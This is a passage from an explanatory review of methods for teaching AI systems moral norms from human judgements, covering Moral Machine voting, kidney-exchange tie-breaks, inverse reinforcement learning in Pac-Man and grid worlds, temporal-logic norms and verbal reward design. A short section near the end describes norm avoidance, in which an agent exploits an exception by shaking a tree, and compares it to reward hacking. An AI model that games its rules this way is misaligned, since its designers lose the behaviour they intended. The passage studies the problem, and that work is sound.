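The summary is needed because a car has only a split second to act, which is too little time to run 1.3 million models. The researchers compared the summary's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the result of a vote among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. The choices matched the vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so conflicts like the one in the example seem to be rare. Neither figure measures whether the decisions are morally right, or even whether the individual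 models match the people they represent.

There is reason to doubt that they match closely, because the average voter answered only about 14 comparisons, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In a test on artificial voters with 20 features each, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct group decision 74.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for models trained on 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and point to later work that treats voters' weights as draws from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each voter's weights. They also describe a food-donation project in Pittsburgh in which many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

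### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some kidney patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap, so that each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant, but often several sets give the same number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the other two, so one of the type B patients will miss out whichever swap the algorithm picks.

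Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used lay people's judgements to break such ties. They ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, between 2016 and 2017. In the first, 100 people each named four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common answer, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came second (53 and 5), and general health came third (44 and 9).

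In the second survey, 289 people chose between imaginary patients who differed in those three respects. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each respondent judged all of them. The researchers then estimated a weight p for each type using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is

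$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
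| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

By this formula, a respondent picks the first type over the second 81% of the time. The ranking also shows that respondents counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they did a past cancer.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match. Among the solutions that match that many, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight, so the weights never reduce the number of patients matched. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because they had never asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another.

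They tested the algorithm on simulated patients and donors, with 20 runs of five simulated years each. Both the standard algorithm and the new one matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm gave every type of patient roughly the same chance of a match, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Nearly all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

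Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using these weights as measures of social benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society gains nine times as much from treating the young one. Freedman and colleagues had a similar worry, so they repeated the simulation with weights in the same order but almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993, and the matches barely changed.

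This answers the objection about size, but the tie-break ignores how divided people were. The weights imply that about a third of respondents would give the kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a past cancer rather than to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. When tied solutions differ only in which of these two patients gets a kidney, the algorithm always picks the 70-year-old. A lottery with two-to-one odds in favour of the 70-year-old would have stayed closer to the answers. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and don't recommend these weights for real exchanges, where choosing weights would need advice from doctors and a say for patients and donors.

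### The same case on another day

These systems treat a person's answer as a sign of a stable preference, but in earlier research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, between 8% and 20% of participants changed their minds when asked again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers about which kidney patient to treat are stable by asking the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

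Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which came up in every session. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. They shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the data from those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

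Stability is the share of showings on which a person chose the patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. On the easy pairs it was at least 99%. On the three controversial pairs in the second study it was between 86% and 88%. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second only 20, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours a week. Participants chose the first patient 63% of the time, and the average participant went against her own usual choice on about one showing in seven. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. (The abstract puts the rate of changed answers on controversial cases at 10–18%. The averages in the main text imply 10–14% for the pairs that did divide participants.)

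Participants' inconsistent answers don't seem to come from carelessness. In the second study, participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1 on one pair. Their answers were also less stable when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the noise models would predict. The correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43.

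The results are more troubling for anyone who wants to model one particular person. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same participant from different days agreed on about 80–85% of pairs, depending on the study and the type of model. Some of that disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. To see how much, the researchers simulated a respondent who always follows one fixed rule, and models of that respondent agreed on 88–90% of pairs. Models of two different participants, each trained on all of that participant's sessions, agreed on 73–80%, only somewhat less than two models of the same participant.

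For a group decision, much of this can cancel out, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect. If 60% of people really favour one patient and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, a single survey will show about 57% in favour, which is still a majority. A narrower majority in a smaller sample might be lost. Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable individuals' answers were, not how often the group's verdict would change. Averaging also doesn't help if people's mistakes tend to be in the same direction.

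### How people reason about the patients

Even if people's answers were perfectly stable, a model of the wrong form could misrepresent their moral judgments. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. They asked participants which facts about a patient matter, had them choose one patient from each of several pairs and explain why, and discussed using AI for such decisions.

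Participants disagreed about which features matter and how to use them. Some weighed one feature against another, some first dropped most features to make the choice easier, and some gave each patient points for favourable features. Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds or other non-linear rules to a feature. Four changed an opinion during the interview. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some of these said more information about the patients might change their decision.

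The systems for cars and kidneys usually assume that a score is a weighted sum, so each extra unit of a feature counts the same. This assumption fails when a feature matters only up to a threshold. For example, someone might care a great deal whether a patient has any dependent children, but not whether there are one or three. No weighted sum over the number of children fits her view, because the weight per child would have to be positive for her to prefer one child to none, and zero for her to be indifferent between one and three. A designer could add a feature for "has any children", but the designer would have to know that people think this way, and wouldn't learn it from having them click on one of two boxes.

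A more flexible model could find some thresholds without help, but it has to estimate more from the same few answers. Boerstler and colleagues tried both linear models and more flexible ones (random forests), and the flexible ones were less consistent from one session to the next.

Keswani and colleagues also care whether a system reaches its decisions the way people do, not only whether it reaches the same decisions. They cite research in which people expected AI systems to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do. A model that predicts a person's choices from weights she never used would give the wrong justification even when it picks the right patient. The sample of 20 participants is too small to estimate reliably how common each way of reasoning is in the population, but it is enough to show that one linear formula doesn't describe everyone. Thirteen participants thought AI could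 be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

### Whether a popular choice is the right one

A large majority can be wrong, so even a perfect record of what people choose would not settle what a car or a hospital ought to do. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, preferred to spare the young, which conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal that automated cars should not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age. The preference for high-status characters was linked to income inequality, so a policy based on such answers might reproduce the inequality that helped to shape them.

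Awad and colleagues write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but they give practical reasons for collecting them. If people reject the ethics of self-driving cars, they won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads, and a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain itself when a car kills a child.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the step from describing preferences to acting on them. Awad had said that the original purpose was purely descriptive, yet he and two of his co-authors helped to propose the voting system, which automates decisions using the same data. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this change of purpose and argue that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, so an approximation that society accepts is the best available. They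 add that designers could build in ethical or legal principles over time and use the vote only where those principles give no answer. This is a reasonable reply for cases that no principle covers, but it doesn't help with age, where the vote conflicts with a proposed principle and someone has to decide which comes first.

Freedman and colleagues address a different part of the problem, which is that people often show biases they would reject. Their first survey filters the attributes, keeping one for the comparisons only if more people think it should count than think it should not. Most respondents rejected race, for example, so the algorithm never received it. The Moral Machine had no such filter, and its visitors had to choose between executives and homeless people whether or not they thought status should matter. Filtering still relies on popular opinion, though on a more general question,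 and Freedman and colleagues concede that subtler biases can get through.

### The option that nobody could click

People who think a car should never choose by age could not say so on the Moral Machine. They had to click on one of two outcomes, and if one killed a child and the other an old man, their choice was recorded as a preference about age. Kidney survey respondents who would rather toss a coin could not say so either. The standard exchange algorithm breaks ties without regard to personal features, but the second survey did not offer that as an answer.

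We can't tell from the averages how many people were in this position. The effect of 0.49 for age would appear if every visitor spared the younger group about three times out of four, but also if 49% of visitors always spared the younger group and the other 51% ignored age. In the second case, a rule that ignores age would have majority support.

Awad and colleagues partly answer this by noting that visitors were free to follow a simple rule such as "let the car always go onward". The program decided at random which group stood in the car's path, so a visitor who followed this rule would have spared the young and the old equally often and moved the average effect of age towards zero. Visitors could therefore ignore age, but only if they thought of it, and the average doesn't distinguish those who did from people who clicked at random. After a session, visitors could also state how much each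 factor had mattered to them. These statements might have shown how many people wanted to ignore age, but the 2018 article did not analyse them.

Forcing participants to choose between two patients may also explain some of the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found. A participant who considers both patients equally deserving still has to pick one each time, so her answers will vary even if her view stays the same. A "no preference" option would help to distinguish indifference from changes of mind. A tie-breaking algorithm could respect such answers by drawing lots when most people see no difference.

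### Language models and the average visitor

Some researchers now use the Moral Machine's answers to evaluate language models rather than to program cars. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a test of two agents fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples) in settings unrelated to cars, one to have "rational" preferences and the other "moral" ones. To see whether these preferences carry over to a new setting, the test gives the car dilemmas to both agents and an ordinary GPT-4o in 200 separate sessions per study and compares their choices with the combined human judgements. The models often refused to answer at first, and safety training has already influenced GPT-4o, so a difference from the human answers may partly reflect what the developer taught the model to avoid.

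*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a single number. It puts up to 10,000 generated dilemmas to each model and estimates the effect of the same nine factors that Awad and colleagues used. The model's nine effects and the nine human ones each define a point, and the distance between the two points measures how closely the model matches human preferences:

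$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here m is the model's effect for factor k and h is the human effect. A model that follows the German commission and ignores age has an effect of 0 where the human average is 0.49, so its distance is at least 0.49 even if it matches people on everything else. A second model that shares the visitors' preference for the young could have a much smaller distance. The measure would then rank the second model as better aligned, although the first may be doing what most of those visitors would have chosen if the website had let them.

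## Demonstrating a norm in Pac-Man and in a rescue task

A person can teach an agent a norm by acting as she thinks the agent should, rather than by choosing between two options that someone else has drawn up. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward from her actions. Researchers have tested this method mostly in small simulated worlds, with programs in place of the people.

### Sparing the ghosts

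In the video game Pac-Man, the player guides Pac-Man through a maze, eating dots while ghosts try to catch him. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, used a version in which a dot is worth 10 points and clearing the maze 500. The player loses 1 point for each step and 500 for getting caught, which ends the game. Two special dots briefly frighten the ghosts, and while they are frightened Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the norm, and the agent had to learn it from examples even though eating ghosts earns points.

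The researchers would have preferred examples from people, but for simplicity they generated them with a program. They trained it on the game's normal points plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then recorded 100 demonstrations in which 3% of its moves were random, to imitate human error. Apart from those random moves, the demonstrations therefore reflected a rule the designers had written themselves.

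The learner inferred a reward that was a weighted sum of four events. The table shows the weights, rescaled so that their absolute values add up to the same total in every column.

| Event | Points in the game | Inferred from ordinary play | Inferred from play that spares ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2 | +3 |
| Clearing the maze | +500 | +122 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +249 | −930 |
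| Getting caught | −500 | −837 | −225 |

The column for ordinary play checks the method. Its numbers differ from the real points but lead to almost the same behaviour, since many rewards can explain one way of playing. In the last column, eating a ghost becomes by far the worst event. The researchers made this easy to learn, though, by telling the learner which four events to consider, including eating a ghost. If the demonstrator had also refused to chase frightened ghosts, the four numbers could not have represented that refusal.

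A policy trained on the inferred reward ate an average of 0.03 ghosts and scored an average of 1,269 points per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. The inferred reward still includes points for dots and for winning, because the demonstrator was playing the game as well as sparing the ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise this mixing of goals. A second policy, trained only on the game's own points, averaged 1,676 out of a possible 2,170.

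### Choosing a policy at every step

The first policy already obeys the norm, so the agent could use it all the time. The researchers wanted both policies because someone who is good at showing what to avoid may be poor at the task itself. The agent might also combine the two policies in ways no demonstrator thought of, and some situations are too dangerous or costly to demonstrate.

A contextual bandit decides which policy acts at each step. This is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options, sees the reward for that option only, and learns which option suits which circumstances. Here, the only circumstance it considers is how far Pac-Man is from the nearest frightened ghost. The reward for its pick is

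$$\lambda\,\big(r^{C} + \gamma V^{C}(s')\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(r^{R} + \gamma V^{R}(s')\big)$$

where r^C is the inferred reward for the step and r^R is the points earned in the game. V^C and V^R estimate how much more of each the agent can expect from the next state s′. The user sets λ, which determines how much the norm counts against the score. At λ = 0 only the game policy plays, and at λ = 1 only the norm-abiding one does.

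As λ rises, the agent switches abruptly from eating as many ghosts as it can (up to λ = 0.215) to eating almost none (above 0.22). A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. Eating a ghost adds 200 points to the game score and subtracts about 930 from the inferred reward, so on the immediate rewards alone it stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 200/1,130, or about 0.18. The real threshold is a little higher, probably because the formula also counts later rewards. No setting of λ in this game makes the agent spare most ghosts but eat a few.

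Above the threshold, at moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to let the game policy play until Pac-Man eats a special dot, switch to the norm-abiding policy while any ghost is frightened, and then switch back. In a longer version of the work, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) explain that they could have added the two rewards together, or pooled two sets of demonstrations, before training a single policy. Instead, they combined finished policies so that an observer can see which one is in control at any moment. This is useful, but the approach works well here because Pac-Man can break the norm only when a ghost is frightened, and the designers gave the bandit a measurement that shows when this is the case.

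### Questions instead of a dial

The Pac-Man system learns from a single demonstrator, and its user has to find a good λ. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) addresses both limitations. It infers a separate reward for each demonstrator, then trains one agent on a weighted sum of these rewards. It finds the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of the agent's attempts. The designer can also add a hand-written reward for the agent's ordinary task to the sum.

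At the start, all sets of weights within a fixed range are equally likely. The agent trains for a while on their average, and then a judge sees two of its runs, A and B, and picks the better one. The method predicts this choice with the exponential rule from earlier, setting β = 1 and taking a run's return to be the weighted sum of its returns under each reward. Weights that predicted the judge's answer become more likely, and the agent trains on the new average. The method looks for pairs of runs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

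The rescue task, called Emergency, uses a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people at random positions and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps, and its hand-written reward gives it 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher and nothing for rescuing anyone. It therefore has to learn the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations. The answers to 25 questions then determine how much weight rescuing people gets relative to fighting the fire.

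Suppose that in one run the agent rescues all six people and spends 20 steps at the extinguisher, and in another it rescues four and spends 45 steps there. The fire reward is 2.0 for the first run and 4.5 for the second. If the reward inferred from the demonstrations is worth 1 per person (an invented figure), three possible sets of weights give these predictions:

| Weight on fire | Weight on people | Score for six rescued | Score for four rescued | Probability that the judge prefers six rescued |
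|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 75% |

The judge prefers the run with six rescued. If the first and last rows were equally likely before, the last is now about four and a half times as likely as the first.

No humans took part in any of this. The six people were markers on a grid, and a program trained to rescue as many of them as possible produced the demonstrations. The judge was a fixed rule that preferred the run that saved more people or, if they tied, the run with more time at the extinguisher. This rule always puts saving people before fighting the fire, which a weighted sum can't do in general. In Emergency, however, a large enough weight on people has the same effect, because a run can earn at most 7.5 from the fire.

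After 25 questions, the trained agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire, apparently the number of steps it spent at the extinguisher. After only 10 questions it consistently saved everyone, though it spent less time on the fire. Peschl and colleagues compared this with an older method that learns one reward from comparisons alone. After 1,000 comparisons, that method saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 on the fire. The two methods were not compared on equal terms, because the older one needed so many more answers due to having neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward.

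### Demonstrators who disagree

Emergency has only one demonstrator, so Peschl and colleagues used a second world, Delivery, to test disagreement between demonstrators. The agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles without stepping on vases. One simulated demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned tiles, but both avoided the vases. A simulated judge answered questions based on a target ratio of the three jobs, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. The researchers repeated the experiment with many ratios, and after 25 questions the agent came close to most of them. It broke more vases when deliveries had a high weight, because the hand-written reward for deliveries doesn't penalise breaking them.

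They also tried a malicious judge, who always preferred the run with more broken vases. For this test they removed the delivery reward, and the agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both inferred rewards penalise breaking vases, and no weighting of the two can reverse a norm that all the demonstrators share. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against bad judges, provided that every demonstrator behaves safely. But it would also stop a good judge from correcting a bad habit that all the demonstrators share.

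Keeping the rewards separate helps at the two gates. If the agent learns from the pooled records of villagers who keep left and villagers who keep right, it can learn a mixture that nobody accepts. If each group has its own reward, say 1 for every pass on its preferred side, any unequal weighting of the two rewards makes the same side better at both gates, and the agent learns a policy the villagers accept. A single answer from the judge could break the tie.

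The method still needs one person, or one consistent source of answers, to decide whose norms count more, so it moves the problem of aggregation from the demonstrations to the questions. Real judges would also be less consistent than a fixed rule. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the target, although carefully chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

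### Teachers who share a standard

Disagreement is easier to handle if it is only noise around something people have in common. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, work out what a learner can recover in that case. Each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and teacher i has the weights

$$w_i = w^{*} + \eta_i$$

where w* is the standard that all the teachers share and η is random noise, drawn separately for each of them. Every teacher acts perfectly by her own weights, and the learner wants a policy that is good by w*. For a justification, they turn to the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. On this view, people share a set of moral rules as speakers share a language, and make mistakes in applying them.

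Their benchmark is a policy that picks one teacher at random and copies her throughout. A learner can do almost as well as this benchmark by matching how often the relevant features occur in all the teachers' records taken together, which two standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning already do. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ and to within an error ε if the records are long enough and the number of teachers n satisfies

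$$n \ge \frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}$$

where d is the number of features. With four features, γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 on returns that can reach 20, and 95% confidence, this requires about 425,000 teachers. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

Copying a random teacher is fairly good by the shared standard, but the gap to the best policy can grow in proportion to the number of features, and adding more teachers doesn't close it. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do better, after spending a long time trying to prove that one could.

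Their counterexample has three options and two considerations. One option is a compromise that does moderately well on both considerations, and each of the others does very well on one consideration and slightly badly on the other. The shared standard weighs both considerations equally, so the compromise is best. But individual teachers favour one consideration or the other, and the options can be set so that exactly a third of the teachers choose each option. If two more considerations are added, a different shared standard makes a different option best and still produces the same three-way split. Even a learner who knew the choices of infinitely many teachers could not tell which standard they shared.

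If the teachers' choices determine the best option and the situation has only one state, the learner can find that option even when few teachers choose it. It searches for the shared weights that would best reproduce the observed split of choices. In a test with 500 simulated teachers, the researchers varied how badly the two one-sided options did on their weak side. When this drawback was small, most teachers chose a one-sided option. At half the level where the three options tie, only about 22% would have chosen the best one. Taking the most popular option fails whenever the drawback is below the tie level, but the learner found the best option every time except when the drawback was almost zero.

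This advantage over a vote depends on the teachers sharing a standard, and on the algorithm being given the features and the form of the noise. If half a village thinks property is sacred and the other half thinks food should never go to waste, the algorithm will infer a midpoint that nobody holds and recommend a compromise that few people chose. Noothigattu and colleagues add that learning from a group whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour.

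### Norms that depend on what came before

All these methods infer rewards that depend on the current step. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that such rewards miss much of what makes behaviour ethical. Their example has three states, which can be pictured as an orchard and a market joined by a crossroads. The norm requires an agent coming from the orchard to go on to the market, and one coming from the market to go on to the orchard. The correct move at the crossroads depends on where the agent has just been, so no reward over these three states leads to the right behaviour. This is the same problem as at the two gates, and it can also be solved by recording the necessary history as part of the state. Arnold and colleagues accept this but point out that something other than inverse reinforcement learning has to decide what to record.

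They put the failure rate in this example at 50%. That is correct for an agent that turns at random, but an agent that always turns towards the market does worse, because it breaks the norm on every visit to the market after the first.

Arnold and colleagues also object that a learner that observes bad behaviour will imitate it. In their example, a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer, and a thief who gets caught pays a penalty of 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so a selfish customer steals whenever that chance is below 30%, and an agent that learns from such customers will steal too. Even with good examples, the learner doesn't see the situations that people avoid because of a norm, and it learns what people do without learning why. Arnold and colleagues think an ethical agent must be able to give reasons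 for its actions, explain what it would have done in other circumstances, and accept correction.

They propose that the agent store norms as explicit statements in logic and seek reward only through behaviour that satisfies them as far as possible. Linear temporal logic can express norms about order. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G for "always", F for "at some point", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The first half of the crossroads norm becomes

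$$G\big(\text{orchard} \rightarrow X(\text{crossroads} \wedge X\,\text{market})\big)$$

which means that whenever the agent is at the orchard, it is at the crossroads one step later and at the market one step after that. Known planning methods turn such a formula into a small automaton that runs alongside the environment and remembers where the agent is in the sequence.

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer the formula from demonstrations, so nobody has to supply it. They look for formulas that are short and explain the observed behaviour well. To measure how well a formula explains the behaviour, they define the violation cost of a run as the smallest number of steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. If the formula is "never be in the neighbour's orchard",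 the discount factor is 0.9 and steps are counted from 0, an agent that trespasses only at step 3 has a violation cost of 0.73, while one that trespasses at steps 3, 4 and 5 has a cost of 1.98. Testing only whether the formula holds would not distinguish the two agents.

A good formula must have a low cost for the demonstrator and a high cost for an agent that acts at random. The comparison with random behaviour excludes empty formulas such as "always true", which any behaviour satisfies. It also eases a problem that Malle and colleagues raised about learning by observation, which is that someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. A random walker would often stray into the neighbour's orchard, so a demonstrator who never does provides evidence of a rule.

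Kasenberg and Scheutz search the enormous space of possible formulas with genetic programming, which keeps and modifies the most successful candidates. They tried this in two simple domains. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) describes a different method for robot tasks, which considers only formulas built from common templates and estimates how probable each one is, given the demonstrations. A robot can use such a formula to assess whether a way of doing the task is acceptable before learning to carry it out.

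Explicit formulas are easier to read and correct than a list of weights, and they can express norms about the order of events, which a reward based only on the current state can't. But a formula can use only the terms its designers provided, such as "orchard" and "market", as the Pac-Man learner could use only its four events. It also doesn't give the reason for the norm. If every demonstrator happened to walk to market before noon, "always go to market before noon" would fit the records as well as a real norm.

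### Learning from people with other goals

The demonstrators so far were all doing the agent's own task. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that such data is expensive and suggest using records of people jogging, shopping or wandering about. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever the person's goal, so actions people rarely take are probably wrong and actions they nearly always take are probably required.

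The agent trains on the reward for its own task plus a correction. If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely than they are to take it, the agent receives a penalty for that action. If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely than they are to take it, the agent receives a bonus for it. The correction grows with the overall difference between the agent's choices and people's in that situation. In all other cases the correction is zero, so the agent is free to pursue its goal in ways people wouldn't.

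In one test, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are on the floor, five of them crying. Entering a quiet baby's square hurts the baby, and entering a crying baby's square comforts it. The robot's own reward depends only on the milk and the number of steps, so all 48,620 of the shortest routes earn the same reward, whether or not they avoid the quiet babies. With the correction, the robot learned to step on fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones. It comforted more crying babies than the "humans" did because it planned a route past several of them, while the "humans" responded only to babies next to them.

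Those humans were simulated too. Wu and Lin generated random walks that followed two rules, to avoid quiet babies and to comfort crying ones nearby, each with a probability of 95%. The walkers had no other habits, so any regularity in their behaviour came from these ethical rules. Real people have many habits that have nothing to do with ethics. If enough people ate ice cream at the beach, an example from Malle and colleagues, the robot could earn a bonus for doing the same. An agent that watered a neighbour's trees might receive a penalty because hardly anyone does that. Wu and Lin recommend collecting data from people with varied goals so that such habits cancel out, but this won't remove habits that people have whatever their goal.

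They also answer the objection about norms and time, which Arnold and colleagues had raised that year. They say a queue that drops old records would let the agent forget norms that people no longer follow. This deals with norms that change over the years, but at the crossroads the norm stays the same and the right action depends on where the agent has just been. The agent still could not work out which way to turn from a record of how often people turn each way.

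### Values, weights and reasons

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to make explicit the values that the earlier systems left implicit in a reward. They distinguish what a value means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding, from how much a given person cares about it. Their method starts with a list of relevant values that someone has already identified. It learns a separate reward for each value, and then a set of weights for each person, called that person's value system. It learns from both demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

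In the orchard, two villagers might agree that taking a surplus apple counts as −1 for respecting property and +1 for avoiding waste. If the first weighs property at 0.7 and waste at 0.3, the act totals −0.4 for her. The second has the opposite weights, so his total is +0.4. MORAL would store these views as two unrelated rewards. The newer method can represent that the villagers agree on how the act affects each value and differ only in how much each value matters, which gives them something definite to discuss.

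The weights are hard to learn when values are correlated. If every apple that goes to waste hangs on a neighbour's tree, records of people leaving such apples alone can show that they rank respecting property above avoiding waste, but not by how much. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. They chose one, in which drivers pick routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's, because its values are correlated. In the other, which is about firefighters, the meaning of the values is the harder part to learn.

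Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, concentrates on reasons. The agent learns its task by reinforcement learning while advisors representing parties such as the user, the police or the manufacturer judge whether it has broken a norm. The advisors exchange arguments for and against applying the norm in the current situation, including exceptions and exceptions to those exceptions. Writing these arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts them from examples of the advisors' decisions. This partly provides the reasons that Arnold and colleagues wanted, since people can trace a verdict to the arguments behind it.

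But exceptions also give the agent a way around a norm. Suppose villagers let the agent take a neighbour's apples only if they have already fallen to the ground. The agent could learn to shake the tree to get more apples. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer never intended. The demonstrations that taught the norm would probably not prevent this, because villagers who would never think of shaking the tree would not show the agent that it is wrong.

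## Describing respectful behaviour in words: the apple orchard study

People who explain their judgements in words can give reasons that a learner would have to guess from a demonstration. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people whether an agent in a simulated orchard was behaving respectfully, and why. A language model then used each person's explanations to judge behaviour that person had not judged. A second study did the same with nine other people and self-driving-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Both studies used real respondents and simulated agents.

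The orchard is a 6-by-6 grid divided into four smaller orchards, each owned by one of four agents. Participants judged the blue agent. The other three are grey, and two of them never move. The blue agent earns a reward for picking apples but not for collecting the garbage that also lies on the grid.

### From a conversation to a score

The system starts with more than 1,000 recorded runs. It groups similar runs and takes the most typical one from each group, so that a handful of examples covers varied behaviour. The participant watches these runs one at a time and, after each, says in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully and why.

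A language model then guesses which features of the behaviour she relied on and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same two studies, gives an example. The model guesses that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests that she could also consider whether it helps pick up garbage or steals apples. She replies to the guess and the suggestions. If her view has changed, she can go back and explain the first runs again, as 7 of the 21 participants did.

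Next, the system looks for runs it can't yet judge. For each run τ in a second pool, the language model gives a probability to the word "respectful" and another to "disrespectful", and the uncertainty is

$$U(\tau) = 1 - |p(\text{respectful}) - p(\text{disrespectful})|$$

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The participant explains the most uncertain run, and her explanation is added to the record. In principle this repeats until no run is too uncertain, but to save time the study allowed only one round. The whole dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

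The conversation with a participant serves as the account of their values, and participants never write out a definition of respect. Every time the language model scores a new run, it receives the full conversation and a text description of the grid and the run, with letters for the agents, apples and garbage and a note of each move. The reward is 1 if "respectful" is the more probable verdict and 0 otherwise.

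Since the model takes a whole run as input, it can apply rules about the order of events, which a Markov reward can't. Participants used such rules. Some wanted the agent to pick up garbage before eating apples, and some thought it could enter another agent's orchard if the other agent had entered its orchard first.

### One run, two scores

In one invented run, the agent walks into a neighbour's orchard, picks up two pieces of garbage, takes no apples, and goes home to pick its own. Maya and Tom are also invented, but participants in the study used all the features that Maya and Tom care about.

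| What the agent does | Maya: it should stay in its own orchard | Tom: it should take nobody's apples and help with garbage |
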